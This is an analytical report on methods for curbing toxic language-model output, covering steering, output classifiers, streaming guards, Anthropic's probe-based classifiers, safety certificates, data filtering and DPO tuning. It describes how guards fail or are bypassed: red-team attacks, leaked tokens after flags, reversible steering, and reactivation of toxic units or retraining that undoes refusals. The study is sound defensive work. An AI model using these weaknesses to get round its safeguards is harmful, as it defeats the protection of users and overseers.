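TIDE's rate of 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective API gives the text an acceptable score, and the same classifier is then used to evaluate the result. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the continuations with a different classifier, Detoxify, and compared TIDE with RAD at similar perplexity. TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was much lower for Qwen3 (0.09 compared with 0.24), but almost the same for Llama 3.1 (0.123 and 0.127) and GPT-2 (0.114 and 0.121). TIDE was also slower, averaging 9 seconds per prompt for Llama 3.1, compared with 1 second for RAD. The method depends on a trained model, the toxicity classifier, despite the paper's title.

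### Wrong estimates, lost fluency and limited access

Most steering methods must estimate the toxicity of a text before it is complete, and the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, "stupid" may turn out to be the start of "stupidly generous". RAD's training makes this harder, because it gives the harmless first words of an abusive comment the same poor rating as the rest. DExperts compares only how likely the next token is under the two smaller models, without looking ahead. TIDE avoids the problem by scoring whole continuations, which also makes it slow. The studies of DExperts and SASA report the toxicity of the final text, not how often estimates made partway through were wrong.

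These methods take the user's message into account, since the models read it along with the text so far. However, DExperts and SASA learned what toxic text looks like from online comments, not from conversations with an assistant, so they may miss an answer that is hateful only because it agrees with a hateful question.

Stronger steering reduces toxicity further but makes the text less natural. For GPT-2 Large, increasing RAD's β from 10 to 500 reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.27 to 0.11 and raised perplexity from 6.7 to 10.1. In the DExperts replication, the researchers lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the text had become repetitive. Perplexity doesn't capture all of the damage, because a fluent sentence can be off topic. In one example from Ko and colleagues, the prompt quotes a man insulting a woman and telling her she has no idea. Llama 2 continued with more abuse, while the steered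 version continued with "what it's like to live with an eating disorder".

Each method also needs some access to the model. DExperts and RAD need token probabilities; SASA, DSCD and activation steering need the internal representations; and TIDE must be able to change the embeddings. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has all of this access, but customers who receive only text can't use any of these methods. Anyone else who runs the model can also reverse the steering, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be used to generate hateful text.

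## Checking the text with a second model

An output classifier is a second model that checks text after the first model has written it. Because it reads the whole sentence, it can recognize "My new neighbour is so stupidly generous" as a compliment, while a steering method has to guess how the sentence will end. The classifier can also read the user's message, and even customers who receive only text from a vendor can run one. However, it requires extra computation, adds some delay, and sometimes flags acceptable text or misses unwanted text.

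### Release, refuse, retry or roll back

The classifier gives each text a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the text is unacceptable. If the score is below a threshold, the software releases the text. Otherwise, it can show a fixed refusal, have the model write a new text, or roll back to the point before the problem and have the model continue from there. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic text but also blocks more harmless text.

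Retrying spares the user a refusal, but it gives toxic text further chances to slip through. Suppose each attempt is toxic with probability p, and the classifier catches a share c of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones. If the software retries until a text passes, the share of released answers that are toxic is:

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the second model catches 95% of toxic drafts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and the system retries until a draft passes. If an ordinary question produces a toxic draft 0.1% of the time, only 0.005% of released answers are toxic. If a hostile conversation produces one 80% of the time, 17% of released answers are toxic. If the system refused at the first flag instead, only 4% of its replies in the hostile conversation would be toxic. A deployer who allows retries therefore needs to limit them.

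Rolling back saves work on long answers. If an answer has ten sentences and the classifier flags each with a probability of 10%, a complete draft passes only 35% of the time, so a system that starts again after each failed draft writes about 29 sentences on average. A system that rewrites only the flagged sentence writes about 11. But it has to run the classifier after every sentence, and the classifier can be larger than the model it checks. *CARE* (2025), which describes a rollback method, pairs a Qwen model of 7 billion weights with a 13-billion-weight guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard stays off the graphics processor except during checks.

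### Checking while the user reads

A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second needs eight seconds for a 400-token answer. If the software checks only finished answers, the user waits those eight seconds, plus the time the check takes, before seeing any text. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each token as the model produces it. NVIDIA explains that streaming shortens the initial wait and leaves the time between tokens largely unchanged, but makes the output harder to guard. The user may read an insult before a classifier recognises it.

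A deployer can compromise by holding back the most recent text. With a buffer of 25 tokens, the chatbot in the example would start half a second late, and the classifier would process each word in some context before the user saw it. The software must also stop sending text once the classifier flags it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that when Anthropic paid outside testers to attack an early version of its classifiers, an implementation error let the testers receive up to 128 tokens, or about 95 words, after the output had been flagged.

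Checking unfinished text also takes more computation if the classifier starts from the beginning each time. Rereading the text so far after each token of a 400-token answer means processing 80,200 tokens in total. A classifier that reads from left to right can store its earlier calculations and process only 400 tokens.

Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms, because one flag is enough to stop an answer. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts at each of 20 checks, and its errors were independent, it would stop 9.5% of clean answers. In practice, consecutive checks cover nearly the same text, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower, though still higher than for a single check at the end.

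One way to reduce both problems is to check only when trouble is likely. Researchers tried this on GPT-2 Medium with 284 prompts that were not toxic themselves but tended to lead to toxic text. Their software rejected possible continuations that were too similar in meaning to a stored set of toxic comments. It set the number of tokens until the next check as follows, rounding up:

2^(200 × (threshold − similarity))

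If the similarity was 0.01 below the threshold, the next check came four tokens later, and at 0.02 below, 16 tokens later. If the text failed that check, the software rolled back. Later checks could be less frequent because, when the researchers checked at every token, the share of continuations they had to reject fell from 42% at the start to 5% after 25 tokens.

| When the software checked | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds per prompt |
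|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.788 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| At every token | 0.106 | 8.1 | 0.72 |
| At every fifth token | 0.132 | 7.8 | 0.52 |
| At chosen points | 0.124 | 7.9 | 0.51 |

Choosing when to check the text saved 29% of the time compared with checking every token. In a test of copying from books with the larger LLaMA 13B, it saved 24%. But on GPT-2, simply checking every fifth token was almost as fast and only slightly less effective, so most of the saving came from checking less often rather than from choosing when to check.

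### False alarms among a million answers

A classifier that seems accurate in tests can be wrong about most of the texts it blocks. If an assistant writes a million answers, of which 0.1% are toxic, a classifier that catches 95% of toxic answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones would block 950 toxic answers and 4,995 clean ones.

| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 toxic answers | 950 | 50 |
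| 999,000 clean answers | 4,995 | 994,005 |

The classifier has removed 95% of the toxic answers, yet only 16% of the 5,945 blocked answers were toxic. If q is the share of answers that are toxic before filtering, the general formula is:

share of blocked answers that are toxic = q × c / (q × c + (1 − q) × f)

This share gets worse as the underlying model improves. If only one answer in 100,000 were toxic, which may be closer to the actual rate for a current assistant in ordinary use, the same classifier would stop nine or ten toxic answers and about 5,000 clean ones. At the original toxicity rate of 0.1%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one clean answer in 1,000 for even half of its blocks to be correct.

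Published scores for guard models can hide this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, ran guard models on three open test sets in partnership with NVIDIA and noted that the field has no common standard for evaluating them. Its main measure was F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The share of correct flags depends on what proportion of the test's texts are unsafe. The classifier in the example would have an F1 of 97% on a test with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, but only 27% on the million answers.

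Whether 4,995 false alarms are too many depends on what the software does after a flag. If it writes another answer without telling the user, and the classifier's errors are random, a second false alarm would follow the first in only about 25 cases per million answers. Errors are rarely random, though, and a retry won't help some users. A classifier that reacts to the vocabulary of abuse will flag every attempt to answer a victim's question about it, and classifiers falsely flag some groups' ordinary speech more often than others'.

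### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers for a commercial chatbot. The figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well classifiers detect toxic text, but the same design would work for that too.

Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping users obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote questions and answers for every category, and other programs translated and paraphrased them. The researchers trained two classifiers on these examples, one for the user's message and one for Claude's answer. The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the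 software stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

In automated tests with attack methods absent from the classifiers' training data, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. The classifiers raised the share of refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

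The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses an exchange classifier, which reads the user's message and the answer together because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. It could also catch a reply such as "Yes, I completely agree" when it endorses a hateful message.

An exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the older pair, so the researchers then looked for ways to reduce this. A lighter classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the lighter classifier uses a third as much compute and passes on 10% of the traffic, the total is 1/3 + 0.1, or 43% of the compute needed to run the better one on everything. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads only to a second look. But the second can't correct the first's misses, because it never sees them.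 If the first stage passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93% of harmful exchanges.

In the version tested on live traffic, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes while writing. SASA, the steering method, uses the same idea to reweight tokens. *ShieldHead*, another checking method, attaches a small classifier to the chatbot's last layer to avoid running a separate model with billions of weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

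Training a probe for streaming raises a difficulty that also affects RAD. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. If the training data label every token of the harmful answer as harmful, the probe learns to give the shared opening a score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the probe's error at each token t by:

w(t) = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z(s) over all tokens s in the answer)

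Here z is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and a high z means "probably harmful". Tokens with low scores get almost no weight in training, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. Training strongly discourages confident false alarms in harmless answers because they get a lot of weight. Averaging keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer.

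When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The software then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. This combination outperformed a pair of separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

The table compares four systems. A serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

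| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 24% for the older pair. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The researchers compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt and retested the older design, its rate was only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two classifiers in sequence. All these refusal rates include justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals must be lower.

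The gain in robustness is uncertain as well. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious failure. At the older system's rate they would have found 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been about 12%. The result is consistent with an improvement but does not establish one. The researchers had also changed the test questions and the rewards after testing the first two systems.

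### OpenAI's monitors and open guard models

OpenAI also uses checks that take little compute to decide when to run ones that take more. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that first uses a fast classifier to determine whether a conversation concerns biology. Only conversations that do are examined more closely. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of an attack. A topic filter would be less useful for toxicity, because an assistant can insult someone in a conversation about any topic.

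OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is slow because it works through a written policy before it classifies a text. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what it assesses and sometimes runs it asynchronously, so the user does not wait for the result. An asynchronous check can lead to a warning, a suspended account or better training data, but it cannot reliably stop the user from seeing unwanted text. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added another monitor for misaligned behaviour, which runs whenever the public version of the model uses tools and, according to OpenAI, requires significant computing power. This monitor looks for signs that the model is acting against its users' or developers' intentions, which is a different problem from rudeness.

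Companies without their own classifiers can download guard models. Recent ones have from about 0.3 billion to 27 billion weights, and many cover hate and harassment as well as violence, weapons and other subjects. The largest are slow because they generate their verdict one token at a time. Some smaller models produce all their scores in a single pass, and at least one family includes a version that scores each token as it arrives. A company that mainly wants to stop insults may do better with a guard model than with a system designed around weapons, but it would have to measure the error rates on its own traffic.

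### What a safety certificate covers

Most deployers learn a classifier's error rate by testing it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) also calculates an upper limit on the risk that remains. Its software lets a model write one claim at a time, roughly a sentence, and runs a guard model after each. If the guard does not rate "safe" above every unsafe category by a set margin, the software discards the claim and the model tries again. If repeated attempts fail, the software makes random changes to the model's stored calculations so that it writes something different.

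To obtain a certificate, a deployer runs the complete system on N sample prompts. The guard gives each answer a risk score from 0 to 1, and R is the average. The average over all future prompts could be higher than in the sample, so the certificate states a ceiling r, the largest value for which:

N × [R × log(R/r) + (1 − R) × log((1 − R)/(1 − r))] ≤ log(1/δ)

The ceiling is too low with probability at most δ. Kang and colleagues also calculate a ceiling from the binomial distribution and use the lower of the two. With an average score of 0.02 and δ = 5%, 100 sample prompts give a ceiling of about 7.4%, and 1,000 prompts give about 3.1%. More testing brings the ceiling closer to the measured average but cannot bring it below that average.

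The certificate limits the guard's score, not the amount of harm. If the guard gives a politely worded slur a risk of 0.01, the slur counts as 0.01 in the certificate, and a model that produced only such slurs could be certified at a low risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the classifier's quality and coverage. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, so new slang or a new kind of customer can invalidate it. And because it limits an average, it guarantees little about any single conversation.

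The tests used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and set a target risk of 10%. The risk stayed below that target in every setting tested. Writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds per prompt. Rolling back took about seven seconds, or under five when the guard stored its earlier calculations, and its average risk was lower than that of choosing from ten answers. In each test, the guard that controlled the writing also supplied the risk score, so the results have the same weakness as TIDE's.

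Kang and colleagues also claim to prove that their basic method, without the random changes, produces exactly the same distribution as sampling full answers from the model and discarding the unsafe ones. The earlier example of a hostile opening A and a friendly opening B contradicts this. The guard passes both openings because each is acceptable on its own, and each begins half of the answers. When the ending is unsafe, the software rewrites only the ending, so A still begins half of the released answers instead of the correct 10%. The proof fails because it leaves out how likely each opening is to lead to a safe ending. Rolling back by one sentence distorts a model's output in the same way as masking one token at a time. The certificate does not depend on this claim and still holds.

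### Why no filter can be perfect

Amer and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact guard for some rules about meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion in *LLM Censorship* for models that can write arbitrary programs and a filter that must classify each program by what it would do when run. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The result rules out only a filter that never errs, and it assumes that programs can be of any length and run for any length of time.

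Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine how much computation a filter needs. If certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, then for some models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and in some settings filtering the output is also infeasible. Filters that use much less computation than the model are at a particular disadvantage, and nearly all commercial filters use less. The theorem concerns filters outside the model, so it does not directly cover probes that read the model's internal calculations.

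Both theorems prove that a filter fails in some case, but not that failures are common. The cases are programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, or text that someone has skilfully disguised. An assistant that insults a customer who asked about a late parcel does so in plain words, which a classifier can read. In the example of a million answers, the filter reduced the toxic ones from 1,000 to 50, and no theorem prevents a better classifier from reducing them further. But the theorems matter to a company that promises its filter will stop every determined attacker, because it cannot keep that promise by buying a larger classifier.

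## Cleaning the training data and tuning the model

Output constraints don't change a model's weights, so they have to catch unwanted text every time the model produces it. A developer who controls the training can try to make the model produce less of it by cleaning the pretraining text or tuning the model afterwards. Both methods affect the weights themselves, so unlike a filter, they still work in copies that people download and run themselves.

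### Filtering pages by list and by classifier

The simplest filters are lists. A site blocklist excludes every page from certain web addresses, and a word blocklist excludes pages that contain certain terms. Both are fast enough for billions of pages, but they let toxic text through, as OpenAI's blocklist did in GPT-2's corpus. Maini, Goyal and colleagues point out in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that lists also miss subtler harm. For example, contempt in polite language may contain no listed word and appear on a respectable site.

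Word lists also remove harmless pages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The list flagged 9.36% of the documents used in the last phase of training. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and classified nearly half of them as harmless, so only 4.96% of the total was removed.

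Rules about a page's form can do even more damage. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that widely used rules for removing low-quality web pages, at their usual settings, would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in the company's selected collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science. These rules do not target toxicity, but the result shows that thresholds suited to ordinary prose can be badly wrong for other kinds of writing.

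A classifier can take context into account, but it needs labelled examples and more computing power. Maini and colleagues had a GPT-4 model score about 10,000 web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5, and give a reason for each score. They then scored the rest of their data with both a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same instructions and a much smaller classifier trained on the labelled pages, and used the higher score for each page.

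Taking the higher of the two classifiers' scores catches more harmful pages but also removes more harmless ones. If each classifier misses 20% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss 4% of harmful pages and wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues add that classifiers carry cultural biases and perform poorly across the web's many languages, and that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context.

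Many developers combine the two methods and run the classifier only on pages that a list has flagged. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. But a hateful page without any listed word never reaches the classifier, and two-stage output classifiers have the same weakness.

### Removing single tokens

Filtering whole documents works badly when a harmful passage sits inside a useful document. If a news report quotes a racist insult in one of its fifty sentences, the filter must either remove the report and lose the other 49 sentences or keep it and let the model learn from the insult. Models can learn even from short passages left in the data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

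They tested a filter that acts on individual tokens. A small classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to determine whether the token belongs to the unwanted subject. Unwanted tokens can then be handled by loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the token as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

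Rathi and Radford used medicine as the unwanted subject because they could measure medical knowledge in small models. They trained models with 521 million weights on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering's advantage grew with model size. With token removal, a model of 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

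The classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contained errors. When the researchers randomly added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate. It removes nearly all the unwanted tokens along with many useful ones, and a large model can learn the useful material from what is left. But stricter filters also made the models worse at everything else.

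Rathi and Radford did not test the method on toxicity, which poses an extra difficulty because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words, whereas many medical terms are medical wherever they occur. Even if a filter removed "stupid" from every insult in the corpus, the model would still learn the word from sentences about stupid mistakes. To remove "people like you should go back where you came from", the filter would have to delete words that are toxic only in combination.

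### A weaker sense of what is toxic

Filtering has another drawback even when the classifier is accurate. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues published one of the early systematic studies of pretraining data. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, models trained on data with less toxicity produced less of it, but were also worse at recognising it in new text. Developers found it harder to teach such models to respond properly to toxic messages.

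This drawback affects output constraints as well. SASA, for example, steers a model using the model's internal representation of toxicity, and a model trained on little abusive text may represent toxicity poorly. An assistant also has to recognise contempt in a user's message to avoid agreeing with it.

Rathi and Radford did not find the same problem with medicine. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They attribute the token-removal model's better result to its only having to distinguish words it had learned from words it had not. This distinction does not help with toxicity, because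 the model has seen the words used in insults many times in harmless sentences.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues tried to keep harmful material in the training data but change what the model learns from it. They filtered 600 billion tokens of web text and treated pages differently according to their scores:

1. They kept pages with a score of 0.
2. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. One original page displayed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with hardly any comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewritten collection has over 100 billion tokens.
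3. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and gives a reason.
4. They rewrote those dialogues as articles about why such behaviour is wrong, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a special token as a warning tag at random places in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. During generation, their software keeps several candidate texts and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest. This is a form of steering, like the methods that estimate C(t), but the estimate comes from the model's own pretraining. Because the software always discards half, it rejects harmless candidates when all are harmless and keeps harmful ones when all are harmful.

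The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the data. They tuned all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then tuned them again on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered after this second round of tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before it.

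| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full system, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the result worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but the safest pages also cover fewer subjects, which could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. It also does not show how much moral education would achieve without the earlier steps. The tags worked only as part of pretraining. When the researchers introduced them during tuning instead, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests.

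The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% appears only after the tuning on mathematics, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. After safety tuning alone, all the models answered almost none of the harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data, so on these tests ordinary safety tuning was enough as long as nobody trained the model further. Cleaner pretraining made a large difference before any tuning and again after the tuning on mathematics. Before any tuning, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

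The tests also measured whether a model helps with harmful requests, not whether it insults anyone, so they provide little direct evidence about toxicity. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in needless refusals in their introduction, but in their results section they report no such increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

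O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with filtering. They trained several models from scratch, some with documents about dangerous biology in the training data and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but that someone planning a biological attack would need.

Always choosing the longest answer in a published set of multiple-choice questions on this subject gave a score of 46%, when chance would give 25%. The study therefore used only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, along with a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

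Even after further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, the filtered models knew less about it than the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by tuning alone. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a tuning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

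The filter did not prevent models from using dangerous information in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the researchers recommend using both methods, though no combination they tried withstood every attack.

This success contrasts with the disappointing results for toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones. To explain the contrast, they distinguish between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies. Precise facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn them if a filter removes those documents. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. A model that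 has learned ordinary English and something about human quarrels can compose an insult without having read one like it.

O'Brien and colleagues call this speculation. They did not test it directly, and they filtered no toxic text themselves. The studies they compare used different model sizes, filters, tuning and tests, and any of these could account for part of the contrast. A fair test would train the same model several times, removing a body of knowledge in one run and toxic text in another, and then measure how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge and the toxic output.

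Other evidence fits the distinction. When Coalson and colleagues deleted the 10% of training examples that seemed most responsible for toxicity, it fell only slightly, so it may not depend on a few documents. Toxicity is also easy to restore, because abusive comments are free and a few hundred were enough to tune a toxic model for DExperts. In biology, a lack of good material may hold back anyone who wants to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents and test questions together cost over $200,000 to produce.

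Filtering can still reduce toxicity. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models produced less toxic text, and further training on clean documents had a similar effect on GPT-2. The evidence against filtering concerns whether the improvement is complete, survives later training, and leaves the model able to handle hostile users well. Even if these problems remain, a lower average rate of toxic text can be useful to a company that runs a model for ordinary customers.

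In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues see data filtering as promising against the misuse of open models. This fits the first half of the distinction, but it doesn't show that filtering can remove a tendency to be abusive.

If the distinction is right, it also applies to unwanted text that is not toxic. A stranger's home address is precise knowledge and usually appears in few documents, so removing it before training should work well. A tendency to drift off topic should be much harder to remove.

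### Tuning by examples and by preferences

Tuning by examples continues a model's training on a small set of chosen conversations. The model learns to predict the answers the same way it learned to predict web pages. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests paired with polite refusals. These pairs made up about 10% of Maini and colleagues' tuning data.

Tuning by preferences uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In the older version, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then rewards the language model for answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second model. For each pair, the software calculates two ratios:

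P = new probability of the better answer / its probability before tuning

N = new probability of the worse answer / its probability before tuning

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(β × log(P / N)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The constant β controls how strongly a change in the ratios affects the loss. With β = 1, σ(log(P / N)) equals P / (P + N). Before tuning, P and N are both 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If tuning makes the clean answer twice as likely and the toxic answer half as likely, the loss falls to −log(2 / 2.5), or 0.22.

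The loss depends only on the ratio of P to N. It would also be 0.22 if the clean answer stayed as likely as before and the toxic one became a quarter as likely. The model can therefore lower the loss and still be able to write the toxic answer. Unlike a mask, tuning cannot give that answer a probability of exactly zero.

### What tuning leaves in the weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model to see how DPO reduces toxicity. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. Part of each layer consists of 4,096 units, and each unit has two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. If x is the model's internal representation of the text so far, this part of the layer adds the following to it:

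sum over all units of a(x · k) × v

The product x · k measures how well the representation x matches the key k. The function a passes on positive products and turns negative ones into roughly zero, so a unit contributes its value only when the text matches its key. Each value makes certain tokens more likely.

To find the units that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 561,808 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The classifier took the model's representation of each comment as input and was right 94% of the time. The researchers then picked the 128 units whose values pointed closest to the classifier's toxic direction. Some of these units promoted swear words, and others promoted insults such as "arrogant", "hypocritical" and "coward".

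The researchers tuned the model on pairs of clean and toxic continuations. To make each pair, they gave GPT-2 a sentence from Wikipedia, let it continue normally for the clean version, and used the steering method PPLM to push it towards abuse for the toxic version. This produced 24,576 pairs, but the tuning needed only about 6,000. They tested the tuned model on 1,199 prompts from the 2020 collection that reliably draw toxic text. For comparison, they also tried a simple form of activation steering on the untuned model, subtracting a toxic direction from its last layer.

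| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Value of one toxic unit subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Classifier's toxic direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

DPO more than halved the toxicity score with only a small loss of fluency, but subtracting a single direction worked nearly as well. The effect of subtraction is evidence that these directions help cause the toxic output rather than merely accompany it.

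After tuning, the toxic units were still there, with nearly identical keys and values. They were less active because many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the representation away from their keys. Suppose a unit's key is (1, −1) and the text produces the representation (3, 1). The match is 3 − 1 = 2, so the unit adds about twice its value. If tuning shifts the representation to (2, 2), the match is zero and the unit adds nothing, although its key and value are unchanged. Lee and colleagues also found a simple way to reactivate the units, which made the tuned model toxic again.

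Tuning also left swear words among the model's likely outputs. Before tuning, the most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. Afterwards it was "work", but the swear word was still the third most likely, so sampling would sometimes produce it.

The small change in the weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because training on only 6,000 pairs could hardly have changed them much. The drop in the units' activity is more informative. Developers now tune models for far longer. For example, Reflection AI's main reinforcement-learning run used over 100 million attempts at tasks, mostly technical ones. An experiment on GPT-2 Medium can't show whether such long tuning also leaves the toxic units in place.

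Larger models show the same pattern in their behaviour. Maini and colleagues' standard model, about five times the size of GPT-2 Medium, refused almost every harmful request after safety tuning, but answered 38.8% of them after some training on mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking failed in a similar way in a model with 6.9 billion weights. Without steering, the tuned Llama model in Ko and colleagues' study of SASA still produced toxic text for most of the hardest prompts. These results show that the ability to produce harmful text survives tuning, but none of the three studies traced the mechanism in the weights, so it may not be the one Lee and colleagues found. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little research had examined how lasting and superficial ignorance differ inside a model.

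Even without an attacker, a company that tunes a safe model on its own customer-service records may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. It should repeat the safety tests after every round of tuning, even when the tuning data has nothing to do with safety.

### How one developer combines filtering and tuning

Reflection AI publishes the weights of its model Beam, so it can't rely on a filter around the product. Beam has 501 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for each token, and Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

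Before pretraining, the company removed duplicate passages to reduce memorisation, filtered out sexual and other explicit content, and deleted sensitive personal details. It plans separate filters for individual harms in future models. Its account of this safety filtering gives no figures for how much text the filters removed or how often they were wrong. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues similarly criticised several leading developers for mentioning filtering without explaining what they removed or how they checked the result.

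Reflection AI describes the tuning in much more detail. It trained a separate copy of the model as a safety "teacher", in two stages:

1. In tuning by examples, a model received the company's safety policy with each request and wrote several answers, including its reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The teacher learned from these answers without seeing the policy, so it had to apply the principles by itself. Safety examples made up 1.6% of its data.
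2. In reinforcement learning, the teacher answered new requests and a judge model scored the answers. A harmful request earned the reward if the teacher refused or redirected it, and a harmless one if the teacher answered it. There were five harmful requests for every harmless one.

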